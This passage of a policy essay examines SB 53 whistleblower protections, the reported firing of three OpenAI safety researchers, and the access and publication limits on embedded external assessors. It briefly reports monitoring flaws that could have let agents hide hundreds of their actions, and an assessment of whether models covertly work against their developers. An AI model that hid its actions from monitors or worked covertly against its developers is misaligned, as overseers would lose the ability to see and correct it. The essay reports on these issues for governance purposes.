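Employees can reveal problems that outsiders wouldn't know to ask about, such as a test result that a manager decided to leave out. SB 53 protects staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for reporting a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the act. An employee can sue over retaliation. If she shows that her report contributed to the company's action against her, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same anyway.

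But the protection covers only her reports to the Attorney General, federal authorities, and people inside the company who have authority over her or the power to fix the problem. It does not cover reports to journalists or outside assessors.

In early October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him it was firing him for how he communicated with METR, but did not say what he had done wrong. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, in a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026).

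OpenAI says it fired the three safety researchers because they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" (quoted in KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). It told the Wall Street Journal that the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside organization and that it had fired nobody for raising safety concerns, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*. All three dispute the company's explanation, and Balesni denies sharing its intellectual property.

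Outsiders can't tell who is right, because OpenAI has not published what the researchers allegedly shared. That information may have needed protecting. Korbak also says he had spent months warning colleagues that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. SB 53 might protect those warnings if he gave them to the right people and they concerned a catastrophic risk. It probably wouldn't protect his conversations with METR, even though they helped the public learn about the attack.

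Whatever the reason for the dismissals, they could discourage other staff from speaking. The three researchers wrote to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee that their former colleagues had become afraid to speak. Staff who don't know what they may tell an assessor are safest saying very little.

The EU's whistleblower rules have covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. They go further than California's law because they can protect people who go public when officials fail to act or the danger is imminent. California could add similar protection for going public as a last resort. It could also protect anything employees tell an assessor to whom the company has given access, at least when the assessor is bound to keep trade secrets.

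### What the embedded assessors may see and publish

OpenAI announced its four embedded assessors on the day California sued the company. In September, its chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged to match Anthropic's promise to give independent evaluators employee-like access.

In an earlier trial of such access, from 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research each sent a researcher to examine OpenAI's monitoring system. They found several weaknesses, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the public got only a broad summary, from which OpenAI could remove sensitive material. The evaluators could not independently disclose what it had removed. OpenAI told them it had fixed the weaknesses in its production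 safeguards, but they had not checked the fixes.

The November agreements cover more ground.

| Assessor | Subject | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Talks mainly to staff whom OpenAI has approved |
| METR | Misbehavior during OpenAI's largest training run by trial and reward | Narrower than the survey METR proposed |
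| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Cannot publish results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but will publish some findings |

Apollo's terms are the clearest about who controls publication. Six of its researchers will work inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI may ask them to remove confidential information, but may not ask for removals just because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo, quoted by thezvi, says it can tell readers how the redactions affect its conclusions. METR and Redwood had no such right in their trial, and SaferAI found no similar promise in the company frameworks it scored in 2025.

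Information from conversations is harder to publish. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was off for a week. Apollo can report this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can verify it independently, for instance from the logs. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can report that and explain how the refusal limits its findings. Readers would then know that something was missing, though perhaps not what. One benefit of this arrangement is that a formal confirmation makes OpenAI responsible for the statement if it turns out to be false.

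OpenAI also controls much of what Apollo sees. It can withhold information because of technical difficulty, security or intellectual property, but it has agreed not to withhold anything merely because it looks bad, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo, the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that none of the four assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI responds that assessors can ask to speak to other employees.

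The rule about unapproved staff seems the most damaging of these limits. An employee who wants to warn an assessor about her own managers would have to let the company know she had been in touch. After October's dismissals, few are likely to try. OpenAI could fix this by letting assessors hear from anyone in confidence and then confirm the information from documents before publishing it.

A bigger gap is that, as thezvi points out, none of the four assessments examines whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Their questions about the models are useful, but the answers would not have settled the argument over GPT-5.3-Codex. METR had also wanted to analyze internal incidents, such as the Hugging Face attack, but the agreed first phase concentrates on the training run. The planned second assessment by Transluce would come closer, because it would examine how test results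 inform decisions to release models.

Anthropic's September pledge was the stronger of the two when the companies made them, because Anthropic volunteered it and Altman followed. Anthropic had also already published METR's partial disagreement with one of its reports. For both companies, a fairly simple test of "employee-level access" is whether an assessor can ask any employee a question and read the safety team's messages, as a new member of that team usually can.

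### How much flexibility developers need

Developers have a reasonable case for keeping some control. They know more than regulators about how their models work, and methods change quickly. A law that required today's tests could force them to spend time on checks that no longer reveal anything. The "trust but verify" approach that Ziosi and colleagues support is based on the same reasoning. Developers also worry that an evaluator could pass their secrets to a rival.

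These arguments make a much stronger case for letting companies choose their safeguards than for letting them control verification. A company may know best which monitor to use, but that knowledge doesn't entitle it to decide whether outsiders can check that the monitor was running. A company can also protect a trade secret while disclosing that it has cut something from a report.

The "trust but verify" approach needs someone with the power to verify. SB 53 gives California's officials summaries and incident reports, but no routine power to inspect a developer's tests. The Carnegie paper acknowledges that the state will need more evaluators and better information about serious incidents. California could let developers choose their tests but require them to keep the test logs for several years and hand the logs to a state-appointed evaluator on request. A company would then have to consider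 that anyone it told about a test might later see the log.
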